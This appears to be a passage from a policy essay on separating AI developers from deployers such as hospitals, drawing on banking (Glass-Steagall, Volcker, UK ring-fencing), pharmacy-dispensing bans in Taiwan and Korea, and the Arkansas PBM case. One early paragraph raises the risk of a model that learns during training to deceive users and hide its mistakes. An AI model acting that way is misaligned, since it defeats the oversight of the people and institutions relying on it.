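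Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI service likewise depends on continuing work by its developer, such as protecting it from hackers and watching for misuse. They imagine a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets, where the danger would come partly from its staff, its strategies and its other systems. A regulator of the whole company could oversee its trading, and presumably its work in a hospital as well. But they take no position on what the regulator should require, so their proposal leaves open how well patients would be protected.

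### Where the danger lies

Supporters of integration and supporters of duties can both object that separation would reorganise the market without changing the model, which is where the danger lies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise during training, and that users would rarely be able to detect them. If a government forced a developer to sell its hospitals, the hospitals would still use the same model. The new owners would be no better at spotting a model that hid its mistakes, and the developer might learn less about how the model behaved there.

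The objection is right about deception, but many failures have more ordinary causes. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. In the earlier sepsis example, the alarm missed either two patients or eight, depending only on the threshold chosen. Separation would change who chose that threshold and whom that person worked for, though not the model itself.

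Advocates of separation also reply that better duties fail when the company that has the information profits from silence. Article 26 requires the hospital to warn the alarm's provider. If one company is both hospital and provider, the only warning it has to send outside is the report to the authorities, and even that depends on someone in the company deciding that there is reason to suspect a risk.

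Some of the evidence for this answer comes from people who favour duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for or disclose those properties. They admit that the public gets much of what it knows about AI's risks from developers, and that this may be disturbing. The exception in Article 25 has a similar weakness, since a provider can avoid the duty to share known failure modes by ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

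Larger fines would help, but they might have to be enormous. Suppose that revealing a flaw would cost a developer $200 million in sales, and that a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the flaw if the developer hides it. A developer that is caught loses the sales and also pays a fine. The fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion before revealing the flaw became cheaper, on average, than hiding it.

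Supporters of rules for each role can reply that frequent audits would make hidden failures more likely to be discovered, and that a developer that runs a hospital has more to lose when its model injures a patient. They can also point out that a developer that finds a flaw in its own tests has the same commercial reason to hide it from independent hospitals as from its own. The value of separation therefore depends on who notices a failure first. If nurses notice it before the developer does, an independent hospital has less reason to keep quiet about it than one the developer runs, but if it shows up only in the developer's laboratory, the hospital has nothing to report.

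## What separating banks from other businesses achieved

Economists can use banking to test whether companies with a conflict of interest hide bad news from their customers. A borrower either repays its bonds or defaults, so they can count decades later how often banks sold the public bad ones. The United States also required commercial and investment banking to be separate for more than sixty years, and that history gives some idea of how well such a boundary holds.

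### The Glass-Steagall Act

A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank underwrites securities, which means that it buys a company's new shares or bonds to resell to investors, or guarantees their sale. Many American banks did both in the 1920s, which created a temptation to shift losses on bad loans to investors. Suppose a bank had lent $5 million to a steel company and could tell from the company's books that it would probably fail. The bank could underwrite $5 million of the company's bonds, assure investors that the company was sound, and have it use the proceeds to repay the loan. The bank would collect a fee, and the investors would take the loss if the company failed. Drucker and Puri (2006) describe other possible abuses in *Banks in Capital Markets*, a survey of the research. A bank could lend investors money on condition that they used it to prop up the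 price of a new issue, or threaten to cut off a borrower's credit unless the borrower also gave the bank its underwriting business.

After the stock market crash of 1929, a Senate committee investigated such practices. Its hearings, known as the Pecora hearings after the committee's lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, focused on the securities affiliates of two large banks, National City and Chase. They built public support for the Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933, which came close to ownership separation. Banks could no longer underwrite most corporate securities or affiliate with a company "engaged principally" in that business. Securities firms could not take deposits, and nobody could be a director, officer or employee of both kinds of firm.

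Congress also wanted to make banks safer, and the same law created federal deposit insurance, as the Cato Institute notes. *Commercial Banks in the Securities Business* (Santos, 1998) explains how insurance and limits on a bank's activities fit together. Depositors can ask for their money at any time, but the bank has put most of it into loans that take years to repay, so even a sound bank can fail if its depositors panic and all withdraw at once. Deposit insurance removes the reason to panic, but it also removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does with their money. If the insurance premium doesn't rise with risk, the bank can gamble at the insurer's expense, and limiting the businesses it may enter gives it fewer ways to do so.

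### Did the banks cheat investors?

If banks had been dumping their bad loans on the public, the bonds they underwrote should have defaulted more often than similar bonds from independent investment banks. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this with industrial bonds issued in the first quarter of each year from 1921 to 1929. They paired each bond underwritten by a commercial bank's affiliate with an investment bank's bond that was issued within six months of it and had the same credit rating, a similar size and maturity, and the same terms for conversion into shares. This produced 121 pairs.

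By 1940, 32% of the investment banks' bonds (roughly 39) had defaulted, compared with 23% of the commercial banks' bonds (roughly 28). The gap was wider when measured by the amount of money raised, at about 28% against 11%. The investment banks' bonds also defaulted sooner. The difference was large among low-rated bonds, where the bank's private knowledge gave it the most opportunity to cheat, and statistically insignificant among the safest ones.

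Matching can only account for differences that the researchers can observe, and the commercial banks may have had better clients than the ratings suggested. This limitation matters less for whether customers suffered, because people who bought bonds from the conflicted banks lost money less often, whatever the reason.

Two other studies in Drucker and Puri's survey support the same conclusion. Ang and Richardson compared 647 bonds from 1926 to 1930 and found similar default rates for both kinds of underwriter, though they did not adjust for differences between the issuing companies. Puri found in 1994 that bank-underwritten industrial bonds defaulted less often over three, five and seven years. She also found that securities underwritten by the two banks at the centre of the Senate hearings defaulted at significantly higher rates than those underwritten by other banks, though the senators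 legislated for the whole industry.

In a 1996 study, Puri looked at prices instead of defaults. She compared the yields on industrial bonds and preferred stock (shares that receive dividends before ordinary shares do) issued between January 1927 and September 1929, adjusting for features of the security and the issuer. A lower yield means that investors paid a higher price. They accepted significantly lower yields when a commercial bank was the underwriter, particularly for preferred stock, new issues and low-rated securities. The underwriter made little difference for foreign government bonds, about which a bank would have had little private information. This pattern suggests that investors trusted the banks because the banks knew their borrowers. The later defaults suggest that they were right to. (Puri co-wrote the survey that describes her own results, but Kroszner and Rajan reached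 a similar conclusion about defaults separately.)

Investors may also have cared how a bank organised its underwriting. Some banks used an internal department, while others set up an affiliate with its own board and capital. In *Organization Structure and Credibility*, Kroszner and Rajan (1995) found that departments got lower prices for the securities they underwrote, even though they seemed to underwrite better companies. The version published in 1997 compared 422 industrial bonds from 1925 to 1929 and found that yields were 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points lower on bonds underwritten by affiliates. On a $10 million bond, that would save the issuer $12,000 to $23,000 a year. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that investors were wary of underwriters who were too close to the bank's lending business. Banks moved strongly towards affiliates during the 1920s. Regulation does not seem to explain the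 move, so banks may have separated underwriting from lending voluntarily to win investors' trust.

That result would support functional separation and ring-fencing, but Puri found almost the opposite. In her 1996 study, securities from internal departments had significantly lower yields than those from investment banks, while securities from affiliates did not. Drucker and Puri attribute the disagreement to differences in samples and methods and do not resolve it.

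Evidence from the 1990s, when regulators let banks back into underwriting through subsidiaries, is also mixed. *Bank Underwriting of Debt Securities* (Gande, Puri and colleagues, 1997) examined the case with the strongest conflict of interest, in which a company issued bonds to repay a loan from the bank underwriting them. It found no sign that investors paid less for these bonds. But *Are universal banks better underwriters?* (Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo, 2011) examined about 4,000 corporate debt securities from the years when the rules were loosening, and found that those underwritten by bank subsidiaries were more likely to default. The gap was widest for risky issues and in the first years after the banks entered the market. The banks may have lowered their standards to win business, or they may have judged risk badly because they were new to the work.

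Focarelli and colleagues' result makes it hard to say that combining the businesses is harmless. But the defaults of the 1920s provide little evidence of the specific abuse Congress feared in 1933, and separation had a financial cost. Kim, Palia and Saunders (2008), in *The Impact of Commercial Banks on Underwriting Spreads*, found that between 1975 and 2004 commercial banks charged about 0.72 percentage points less than their rivals to underwrite a company's first sale of shares, or $720,000 less on a $100 million sale. According to Drucker and Puri, fees on bonds fell after banks entered that market in 1989, while fees on shares, where banks still did little business, did not fall in the same way.

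### How the wall came down

Congress had banned banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in underwriting, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to decide what "principally" meant. From 1987 it let banking groups set up "Section 20 subsidiaries", named after the relevant part of the Act. These could underwrite otherwise forbidden securities as long as that business brought in no more than 5% of the subsidiary's revenue. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in December 1996, although the wording of the law did not change. Permitted work such as underwriting government bonds counted towards total revenue, so a bank could also do more forbidden underwriting by moving more permitted work into the subsidiary.

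In exchange for allowing banks to have securities affiliates, the Fed imposed a form of functional separation through rules called firewalls. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* counts 28 of them. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*, a bank and its affiliate could not share officers, directors or employees or market each other's services, and the affiliate could not have full access to the bank's customer records. The firewalls were meant to prevent conflicts of interest and to keep the affiliate from benefiting from the government support that only banks receive. The Fed removed most of them in 1997, ten years after it had allowed the first affiliates.

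The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 then repealed the bans on affiliation and shared managers. A bank still could not underwrite corporate securities itself, but its sister company could do so without limit. The magazine *Financial History* (2022) describes a determined campaign by large banks in the 1980s and 1990s to weaken and then repeal the separation, helped by agencies and courts that opened loopholes. Economists' doubts about the original case for separation also gave reformers a respectable argument. Stanford Business School's *New Argument for Freeing Banks* presented Puri's research as a reason to relax the barriers while Congress was still debating them.

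### Banks and ordinary businesses

A second American boundary separates banks from commercial businesses such as shops, factories and airlines. It is closer to a rule that would keep AI developers out of hospitals, because the businesses on each side do quite different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (1996) gives two traditional reasons for it. The risks of commercial ventures could endanger the payments system, and a bank might favour a business it owned over that business's competitors. For example, a bank that owned one of a town's two bakeries could refuse to lend to the other.

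Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that owns a bank may generally hold no more than 5% of the voting shares of a business in a forbidden field. Companies soon found ways around such limits. At one time the law defined a bank as a company that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans, so a retailer could own a "nonbank bank" that did only one of these. Congress banned new nonbank banks in 1987 but let existing ones continue. The Fed also allowed the Japanese bank Sumitomo to buy a large but passive interest in the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The 1999 Act left the 1956 limits mostly in place, so they have lasted longer than Glass-Steagall. Jayapal's AI charter, which would stop AI companies from owning retailers, banks and drug companies, is closer to those limits than to Glass-Steagall.

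It is harder to tell whether the boundary has protected anybody. Germany and Japan let banks own shares in the companies they lend to, but Drucker and Puri thought in 2006 that the consequences were still unclear. The closest American evidence they describe is about underwriters that took a start-up public when they already held a stake in it through a venture capital fund. Gompers and Lerner studied 885 venture-backed initial public offerings from 1972 to 1992 and found that companies whose underwriters held such a stake did at least as well over the next five years as the others.

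### The argument over 2008

The 2008 financial crisis revived the case for separation. In a paper for the Cato Institute, McDonald (2016) noted that the Republican platform that year called for restoring Glass-Steagall and the Democratic platform called for an updated version.

People who blame the repeal usually mean the gradual loosening of the rules that ended with the 1999 Act. Financial History argues that regulators let banks do more and more securities business and let securities firms become "shadow banks". These firms funded themselves with very short-term borrowing that worked much like deposits but had no deposit insurance, so they could suffer runs. Supporters of this view can also point to Citigroup, formed in 1998 by a merger that the old rules would have forced it to partly undo. It needed a government rescue ten years later.

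Defenders of the repeal reply that the best-known failures would have happened anyway. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks independent of any large commercial bank, as Glass-Steagall had required. Many commercial banks lost money on mortgages, which the 1933 law had always let them make. The repeal may even have helped in the emergency by making it easier for JPMorgan Chase, a commercial bank, to buy Bear Stearns before it collapsed. Michel (2016), in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, finds virtually no evidence that banks in the securities business were weaker than specialised banks even before 1933.

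The defenders are probably right about the 1999 Act taken alone, since the firms at the centre of the panic did not need it to get into trouble. Their answer on shadow banks is weaker, because regulators allowed firms outside the banking system to do something very like banking without the insurance and supervision that banks had. Separating two businesses by law does little good if one can start doing the other's work under a different name.

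### The Volcker rule

After the crisis, Congress passed a narrower ban, the 2010 Volcker rule, rather than restoring the old separation. The rule bars banking groups from proprietary trading (short-term bets on prices with their own money) and restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. They may still act as market-makers, standing ready to buy and sell securities when customers want to trade.

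But the two activities can look identical. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of a company's bonds on a Monday and no other investor wants them yet. The bank buys them and sells them on Friday for $51 million. This was market-making if the trader bought the bonds to serve the pension fund, but a forbidden bet if he bought them because he expected the price to rise, and he may well have had both reasons. An inspector can look for indirect signs, such as whether the bank holds more bonds than its customers are likely to want, or whether it pays traders for rising prices instead of for customer business. Strict inspection will make banks reluctant to buy from the pension fund at all, while lenient inspection will let traders pass off bets as customer service.

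Regulators could see fairly easily whether a bank owned a securities firm, which fits Narechania and Sitaraman's argument that it is easy to check whether a company has entered a forbidden business. Their argument has trouble with a ban on one kind of trade inside a permitted business, which takes as much judgement to enforce as the conduct rules that separation is supposed to replace. An AI rule could have the same problem if it let a developer's engineers maintain a hospital's sepsis alarm but not operate it, since an engineer who adjusts the alarm's threshold every week may be doing either.

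### Ring-fencing in Britain

On the advice of an independent commission in 2011, Britain's Parliament required the largest banks to put ordinary retail banking into a separate legal entity, which could stay in the same group as the investment bank. The rules took full effect on 1 January 2019. This ring-fenced bank holds the deposits of households and small businesses and must be able to keep running if the group's investment bank fails. The rules first covered banks with more than £25 billion in retail deposits, and the threshold rose to £35 billion in February 2025. Five groups have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

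An independent review in 2022 found that the fence had made the big retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. However, none of the five groups has failed since 2019, so the fence's main purpose is still untested.

The costs are easier to observe. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) compares banks that had to restructure a lot with banks that had to restructure less, and loans that would run past the date of the split with loans that would not. After the split, banks could use retail deposits, a cheap source of money, only for business inside the ring-fence, so they put more into mortgages and cut back their part in large shared loans to big companies. Mortgages became cheaper, but the big banks also took a larger share of the market and pushed small banks, which the rule did not cover, into riskier lending.

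Banks complained about the restrictions, and in 2025 the government began a review. It decided to keep the ring-fence but loosen it, according to HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (May 2026). Ring-fenced banks would get a "New Growth Allowance" for activities the rules otherwise forbid, worth up to 10% of their assets after weighting for credit risk. The Treasury thinks this could make up to £80 billion of financing available to businesses and infrastructure. It argues that when a ring-fenced bank can't sell a growing company a product it needs, the company has to go to another part of the group or another lender, where borrowing costs more. From 2010 to 2019, funding from retail deposits was about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than funding from financial markets, a difference of £700,000 a year on a £100 million loan.

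The government also refused some banks' request to move money across the ring-fence without holding capital against the risk. Other banks worried that this would damage depositors' confidence in the system, and the Treasury decided that it would make the two halves of a group more dependent on each other and put basic services at risk if one failed. The regulator will, however, consult on letting the two halves share operational resources. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) set a deadline of 8 September for comments on the allowance and related changes. Some of the package also needs new legislation, which was still in progress in July, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026).

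Britain has kept the financial part of its bank separation rules strict but is reconsidering the operational part, seven years after the rules took full effect. The Treasury still describes the rules as the most comprehensive of their kind among comparable countries.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the case for separating banks depends on features that AI developers do not share. A developer does not fund itself with insured deposits, so buying a hospital would not let it take risks with money that the government guarantees. A failed sepsis alarm in one hospital would also not cause a run on other hospitals, as one bank's failure can cause a run on other banks. The case for ring-fencing applies better, because clinics, like retail banks, need to keep operating if their owner fails.

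The worry about a company vouching for something it has a stake in applies more directly to AI. A bank could tell investors that a borrower was sound when the sale of the borrower's bonds would repay the bank's own loan. A developer that owns a hospital is in a similar position when the hospital has to decide whether the developer's model is safe. But the evidence from the 1920s is a reason not to assume that such a company will cheat, because most of the banks seem to have behaved well and two unrepresentative ones drove the legislation.

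But the banks had strong reasons to be honest. Investors knew that banks had a conflict of interest and could pay less for their bonds or buy from an independent underwriter instead. Kroszner and Rajan thought that the public had taken possible conflicts into account. When a bond defaulted, everyone could see the default and knew who had sold the bond. If a hospital belongs to the company that made its sepsis alarm, a patient who arrives at the emergency room with sepsis cannot ask for a discount to make up for the conflict of interest. If the alarm misses the infection and the patient dies, the death may look like any other death from sepsis. A developer that ran hospitals would therefore face less pressure to be honest than a bank did in 1927, unless someone outside the company could compare its patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals.

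The 1990s evidence suggests that inexperience is also a risk, even when no one is dishonest. Focarelli and colleagues found the worst results when banks were new to underwriting, and a developer that bought its first hospital would be new to medicine. An outright ban would prevent those early mistakes, but it would also prevent the developer from ever becoming good at the work. The history of Glass-Steagall also suggests that the wording of such a ban would matter greatly. If a law barred developers from being "principally engaged" in health care, some agency would have to decide what percentage counted, and developers could keep asking it to raise the limit.

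## What dividing roles in medicine changed

Medicine's example of the kind of separation proposed for AI developers and deployers is the rule that the doctor who prescribes a drug may not also sell it. Drug approval is different, because a company needs a government agency's approval before it can sell a new drug, but the same company may invent, test, manufacture and sell it. Taiwan and South Korea adopted versions of the ban on prescribers selling drugs recently enough for researchers to measure the effects.

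### Who does what in a drug trial

In the United States, the company developing a new drug usually sponsors the trial. It pays for the work and writes the trial plan, which sets out which patients may join, what treatment the drug will be compared with and which result will count as success. Before any patient takes the drug, the sponsor sends the plan and its laboratory results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop the trial from starting. An ethics board must also approve the plan. The board checks that the risks to patients are reasonable and that the consent form describes them honestly, and it can withdraw its approval later.

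The sponsor then recruits investigators, usually hospital doctors. They enrol patients, give them either the drug or the comparison treatment, and record what happens. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting which, so their hopes are less likely to bias the records. The sponsor collects and analyses the results and, if they are good enough, applies to sell the drug. The FDA's own doctors and statisticians can reanalyse the data patient by patient, and its inspectors can visit the hospitals. The agency then approves the drug for particular uses, asks for more evidence or refuses.

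Under the same arrangement, the developer of a sepsis alarm could design the test, pay hospitals to run it and analyse the results. An outside agency would decide only whether the results were good enough.

### What the sponsor's money does to the results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 of every 100 other studies found this, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, though only six papers had looked at that. For side effects, the estimate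 was too imprecise to show whether funding made a difference.

Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The journal version of the review, also called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found no difference in how well the two kinds of study randomised patients or followed them up, and found that the industry-funded ones were more often properly blinded. But a sponsor can influence the result even when a trial does all of this well. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways to do so, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of a rival's, and even a well-run trial would then find the new drug better.

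Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials only when early results look promising. The review also covers the studies that doctors read, not the decisions of the FDA, which sees much more of the data. Still, a developer testing its own sepsis alarm could skew the results as a drug company can, by comparing the alarm with an outdated one or choosing hospitals with unusually tidy records. A reviewer who saw only the final results might miss this, so outside review works best when the reviewer can object to the test before it begins.

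### Doctors who sold drugs in Taiwan

In many Asian countries doctors have traditionally sold the drugs they prescribe. When Taiwan created its national health insurance in 1995, the insurer paid doctors a flat NT$30 (about $1) a day for the drugs they handed out at most visits. A doctor who bought the pills for less kept the difference. Unofficial estimates put the profit at half of all drug fees, and drug companies often paid rebates too. In the late 1990s patients received medicine at about 97% of outpatient visits.

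The size of the profit could also affect which drug a patient got. According to GaBI Online's *Integrated prescriber dispensing can slow generic growth*, Taiwanese doctors tended to dispense whichever drug had the widest gap between its discounted wholesale price and the price the state paid them. This was usually the expensive branded original rather than a generic.

The government tried to remove this incentive in March 1997 by barring doctors in Taipei and Kaohsiung from dispensing drugs to most patients. It extended the rule to Taichung and Chiayi a year later. Doctors threatened to leave the national insurance programme over the plan, according to The Pharma Letter's *ROC doctors protest on separation of drug dispensing*. The government made a large concession by letting clinics continue dispensing if they hired their own pharmacists. Doctors at these clinics kept the profit on the drugs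 because the pharmacists were paid a salary.

The rule took effect city by city. Researchers used insurance claims from more than 55 million visits to compare the reform cities with Hsinchu and Tainan, which did not have the rule yet. Drug use had followed similar trends in both groups before the reform, so any later difference was probably due to the rule.

There was hardly any difference across the reform cities as a whole, and doctors still prescribed drugs at more than 90% of visits. But clinics that hired a pharmacist behaved very differently from those that did not. The table gives the share of visits at which the doctor prescribed nothing, in the three months before and the three months after the rule.

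| Clinics | Taipei and Kaohsiung | Taichung and Chiayi |
|---|---|---|
| Without their own pharmacist | 4.7% before, 20.9% after | 3.9% before, 32.6% after |
| With their own pharmacist | 1.6% before, 3.2% after | 1.8% before, 3.4% after |
| Comparison cities, same months | 2.7% before, 3.8% after | 2.6% before, 3.7% after |

Relative to the comparison cities, drug spending per visit at clinics without a pharmacist fell by 12% in Taipei and Kaohsiung and by 36% in Taichung and Chiayi. It barely changed at clinics with a pharmacist. More than 60% of clinics hired a pharmacist, including 95% of the busiest ones in Taipei and Kaohsiung, so the rule had the least effect where doctors saw the most patients.

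The clinics chose whether to hire, and doctors who cared less about drug income may have been less likely to do so. However, the two kinds of clinic had followed similar trends before the reform. When the researchers looked only at larger clinics, they found an effect about half as large in Taipei and Kaohsiung and almost unchanged in the other two cities. They estimated that closing the loophole would save between 3.5% and 12% of the country's outpatient drug spending.

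Using on-site pharmacists was a mild form of functional separation. The pharmacist handled the drugs, but the doctor still collected the profit, and prescribing did not change. Separate managers and accounts might have made some difference, but they would not have removed the doctor's financial reason to prescribe.

Separation did not save money overall. The government had raised doctors' consultation fee by NT$25 a visit to win them over, and had doubled pharmacies' dispensing fee. Those increases used up what the insurer saved on drugs. Doctors do not seem to have ordered extra tests or called patients back more often to make up their lost income, though many economists would have expected them to. The insurance claims did not record which drugs patients took, so nobody could check directly whether patients were better off. But about half of outpatient visits were for colds or flu, so many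 of the prescriptions that doctors stopped writing were probably unnecessary.

In Taiwan, doctors who owned pharmacies prescribed 7.6% more drugs than those who did not. Combining the two businesses brought no measurable efficiency in treating respiratory infections, diabetes or high blood pressure, though one might expect it to improve coordination or reduce waste. This is a weak comparison for AI, because a developer could learn a great deal from a hospital about how to improve its model, while little that a pharmacist learns from a clinic would improve the pills.

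### The pharmacy next door

Hiring a pharmacist was the legal way around the rule, but some doctors instead sent their patients to a pharmacy with which they had an arrangement. Chen, Chou and Hwang (2006), in *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy*, measured this by calculating the share of each clinic's outside prescriptions filled by its most-used pharmacy. At 811 clinics the share was at least 99%. Some of these pharmacies may simply have been the closest, but Chen and colleagues worried that pharmacists who depended on one clinic had lost their professional independence. Such a pharmacist is unlikely to question a doctor's prescription.

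Other doctors owned the outside pharmacy. *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers' behaviour* describes how a 2002 payment reform helped these "gateway" pharmacies gain a larger share of the market, while clinics that did not own one lost income. General practitioners with many patients were among the most likely to set one up. So a policy meant to take doctors out of the drug business rewarded those who stayed in it by owning pharmacies.

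Sher and Chen point out in *Why Do Hospitals and Clinics in Taiwan Not Release Prescriptions?* that Taiwan never passed a law requiring doctors to release prescriptions to outside pharmacies. They wanted to know whether doctors kept the prescriptions that earned them the most. Because clinics do not publish what they pay for drugs, Sher and Chen estimated the profit from how much the government cut each drug's price the following year. A large cut suggested that clinics had been buying the drug for much less than the insurer paid. Using records from 2008 and 2010, more than ten years after the reform began, they found that doctors were less willing to release a prescription when the profit was larger.

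### South Korea's stricter ban

South Korea introduced its own ban in 2000, and doctors fought it harder. They held four general strikes in the months after it took effect, each lasting more than a week, and partial strikes continued in November while the government negotiated with doctors and pharmacists.

Before the ban, Korean doctors profited from drugs much as Taiwanese doctors did. They prescribed antibiotics to 59% of patients, against a World Health Organization recommendation of 23%. After the ban, they prescribed fewer drugs of all kinds and gave fewer antibiotics to patients with viral illnesses, according to a US health agency's summary, *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the drop in antibiotics for these patients is better evidence than Taiwan's that a ban can improve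 treatment as well as reduce prescribing.

The two reforms suggest that separation works when the people giving advice actually stop profiting from it, and that those who lose the profit will resist. Taiwan avoided the worst of the conflict by letting most of its doctors keep the profit. A government that wanted a developer to sell a chain of hospitals might also have to choose between facing that resistance and letting the developer keep the profit.

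### Arkansas and the pharmacy benefit managers

Americans are now arguing about a different boundary, between pharmacies and the companies that decide what pharmacies get paid. These companies, called pharmacy benefit managers, run prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers. When a patient collects a prescription, the pharmacy asks the benefit manager what the plan covers and how much the patient owes. The benefit manager later pays the pharmacy and bills the plan.

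Some managers also own pharmacies, so they can send patients to their own shops and pay those shops more than they pay rival pharmacies for the same drug. The three largest managers handled 79% of prescription drug claims, covering about 270 million people, according to a 2024 Federal Trade Commission report described in Arkansas Advocate's *Federal judge will decide whether to block state's new pharmacy benefit manager* (2025). The commission concluded that managers were eliminating competition and raising drug prices at patients' expense.

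In 2025 Arkansas became the first state to ban pharmacy benefit managers from owning pharmacies. Its Act 624 bars them from holding a retail pharmacy permit or acquiring a direct or indirect interest in one. Earlier state laws had regulated payments, transparency and access to pharmacies, whereas White & Case's *Arkansas Bans PBMs from Owning Pharmacies, Escalating Scrutiny of Vertical Integration* calls this one a categorical separation of ownership. CVS, which owns both a benefit manager and a large pharmacy chain, said it would have to close 23 stores in the state, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Court blocks Arkansas law barring PBMs from operating pharmacies*.

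The ban never took effect. Judge Brian Miller blocked it in July 2025 in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Rodney Richmond, et al*, an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. He accepted that owning both businesses creates a conflict of interest but can also make the industry more efficient. His main objection was that Arkansas seemed to be protecting local companies from out-of-state ones, which the US Constitution generally forbids states to do. The Act's text referred to tactics that had "driven locally-operated pharmacies out of business". Miller also found that the Act probably conflicted with the federal health programme for the armed forces, which had contracts with some of the managers.

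Miller then compared the ban with conduct rules that Arkansas already had. One required managers to pay pharmacies at least what a drug had cost them. Another stopped managers from paying independent pharmacies less than their own, and a third stopped them from shutting out any pharmacy that accepted a health plan's terms. Miller thought these rules were enough to control the conflict of interest, so the state did not need a ban. Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, think an ownership rule is better because officials can enforce it more easily.

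The conduct rules have since had mixed results in court. By April 2026 federal appeals courts had struck down rules in Tennessee and Oklahoma that made managers accept any willing pharmacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Pharmacy Laws Under Microscope After Appeals Court Rulings* (2026). In June another appeals court threw out part of a different Arkansas law that required managers to have enough pharmacies near their members, according to Mintz's *State Regulation of PBMs Subject to Robust Legal Challenges* (2026). But Arkansas won a case in August over a rule on dispensing fees, as DeMillo's *Appeals court says Arkansas can enforce dispensing fee rule on PBMs* (2026) reports. The ownership ban was still blocked at that point, with the state's appeal due for argument in September, and nobody yet knows how the ban would affect drug prices.

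Two arguments Miller rejected matter for AI. The managers said the ban took their property without compensation and punished a few identifiable companies without a trial. He thought both claims were likely to fail, the second because the ban applied to any manager that owned a pharmacy, however few there were. Frontier developers are also few and easy to name, so they would probably make the second claim too. Miller blocked Act 624 mainly under the rule against favouring local businesses, which limits the states but not Congress.

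Tennessee passed a similar ban in May 2026, to take effect in July 2028. Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Pharmacy Law Aims to Avoid Arkansas' Fate in Court* (2026) reports that legislators left out any language about protecting local pharmacies and exempted military contracts. The managers have sued anyway. CVS says it would have to close 136 stores in Tennessee and argues that the ban would make it harder for rural residents to get medicine. This is the company's own forecast in a lawsuit, and another pharmacy might buy some of the stores, but patients could lose their nearest pharmacy if nobody did.

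Competitors also stand to gain from these bans. Associations of independent pharmacists filed a brief defending the Arkansas law (BenefitsPRO, 2025), and plaintiffs in the Tennessee lawsuits claim that several legislators who backed the ban own drugstores. The conflict of interest is still real, but legislators considering a ban on developer-run hospitals should expect existing hospital groups to support it enthusiastically, whether or not it would protect patients.

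### Who recommends the model

A developer that ran a hospital would be in much the same position as a Taiwanese doctor selling pills. Suppose it earned $2 each time its model reviewed a patient's chart. The hospital would have to choose between daily and hourly reviews, and its owner would prefer hourly. Most patients could not judge whether they needed reviews that often, and insurers would pay much of the bill.

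The same conflict can arise when the developer doesn't own the deployer. An engineer from OpenAI's deployment company who works inside a bank may help decide how much of the bank's work to give to OpenAI's models. This arrangement would satisfy a rule about ownership because the bank is a separate company, but the engineer still works for the seller. Unlike a patient with a cold, though, the bank can compare results and prices. To copy South Korea's ban here, a government would have to stop the developer's engineers from advising on how much to use the model.

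Taiwan's next-door pharmacies suggest how companies might get around an ownership rule. A developer could sell its hospitals to a friendly company, sign a long exclusive contract with it and take a share of its revenue. An inspector who checked only the share register would see two separate companies. The inspector would also have to read the contracts and follow the payments to find the conflict of interest, so the rule would be harder to enforce than its supporters hope.

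Drug-style approval would avoid these problems by testing the product and letting the developer keep its hospitals. It would suit a sepsis alarm less well than a drug, because a developer can update its model after approval. It would also leave doctors and hospitals to decide when to use the product. Most of the antibiotics that Korean doctors gave to patients with viral infections worked well against bacteria, so no approval process would have kept them off the market. Similarly, a regulator could approve a sepsis alarm for intensive care, and a hospital owned by the developer could still switch it on for every patient.

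## What unbundling did in electricity, railways and aviation

Many governments split up electricity companies and railways in the 1990s and 2000s, a policy known as unbundling. Because these companies run dangerous machinery, which banks and pharmacies do not, their experience is a better guide to whether splitting a company makes hazardous work less safe. It also gives some idea of whether two companies joined by contracts cost more to run than one.

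### Separating the grid from the power stations

Supplying electricity to a home involves four jobs. A power station generates the electricity, high-voltage lines carry it long distances (transmission), local wires take it to the building (distribution), and a retailer buys it wholesale and bills the customer. In the early 1990s, most American customers got their electricity from a company that did all four jobs. State regulators set the company's prices to cover its costs and give it a return on its investments.

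Building a second set of wires would be wasteful, so transmission and distribution are natural monopolies. Power stations can compete, but only if they can all reach customers. A company that owns both the wires and some of the power stations has the same temptation as the railroad that owned a coal mine. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015) explain in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* that once an independent power station has been built, the grid owner can demand a large share of its profits. Investors who expect this will not build one.

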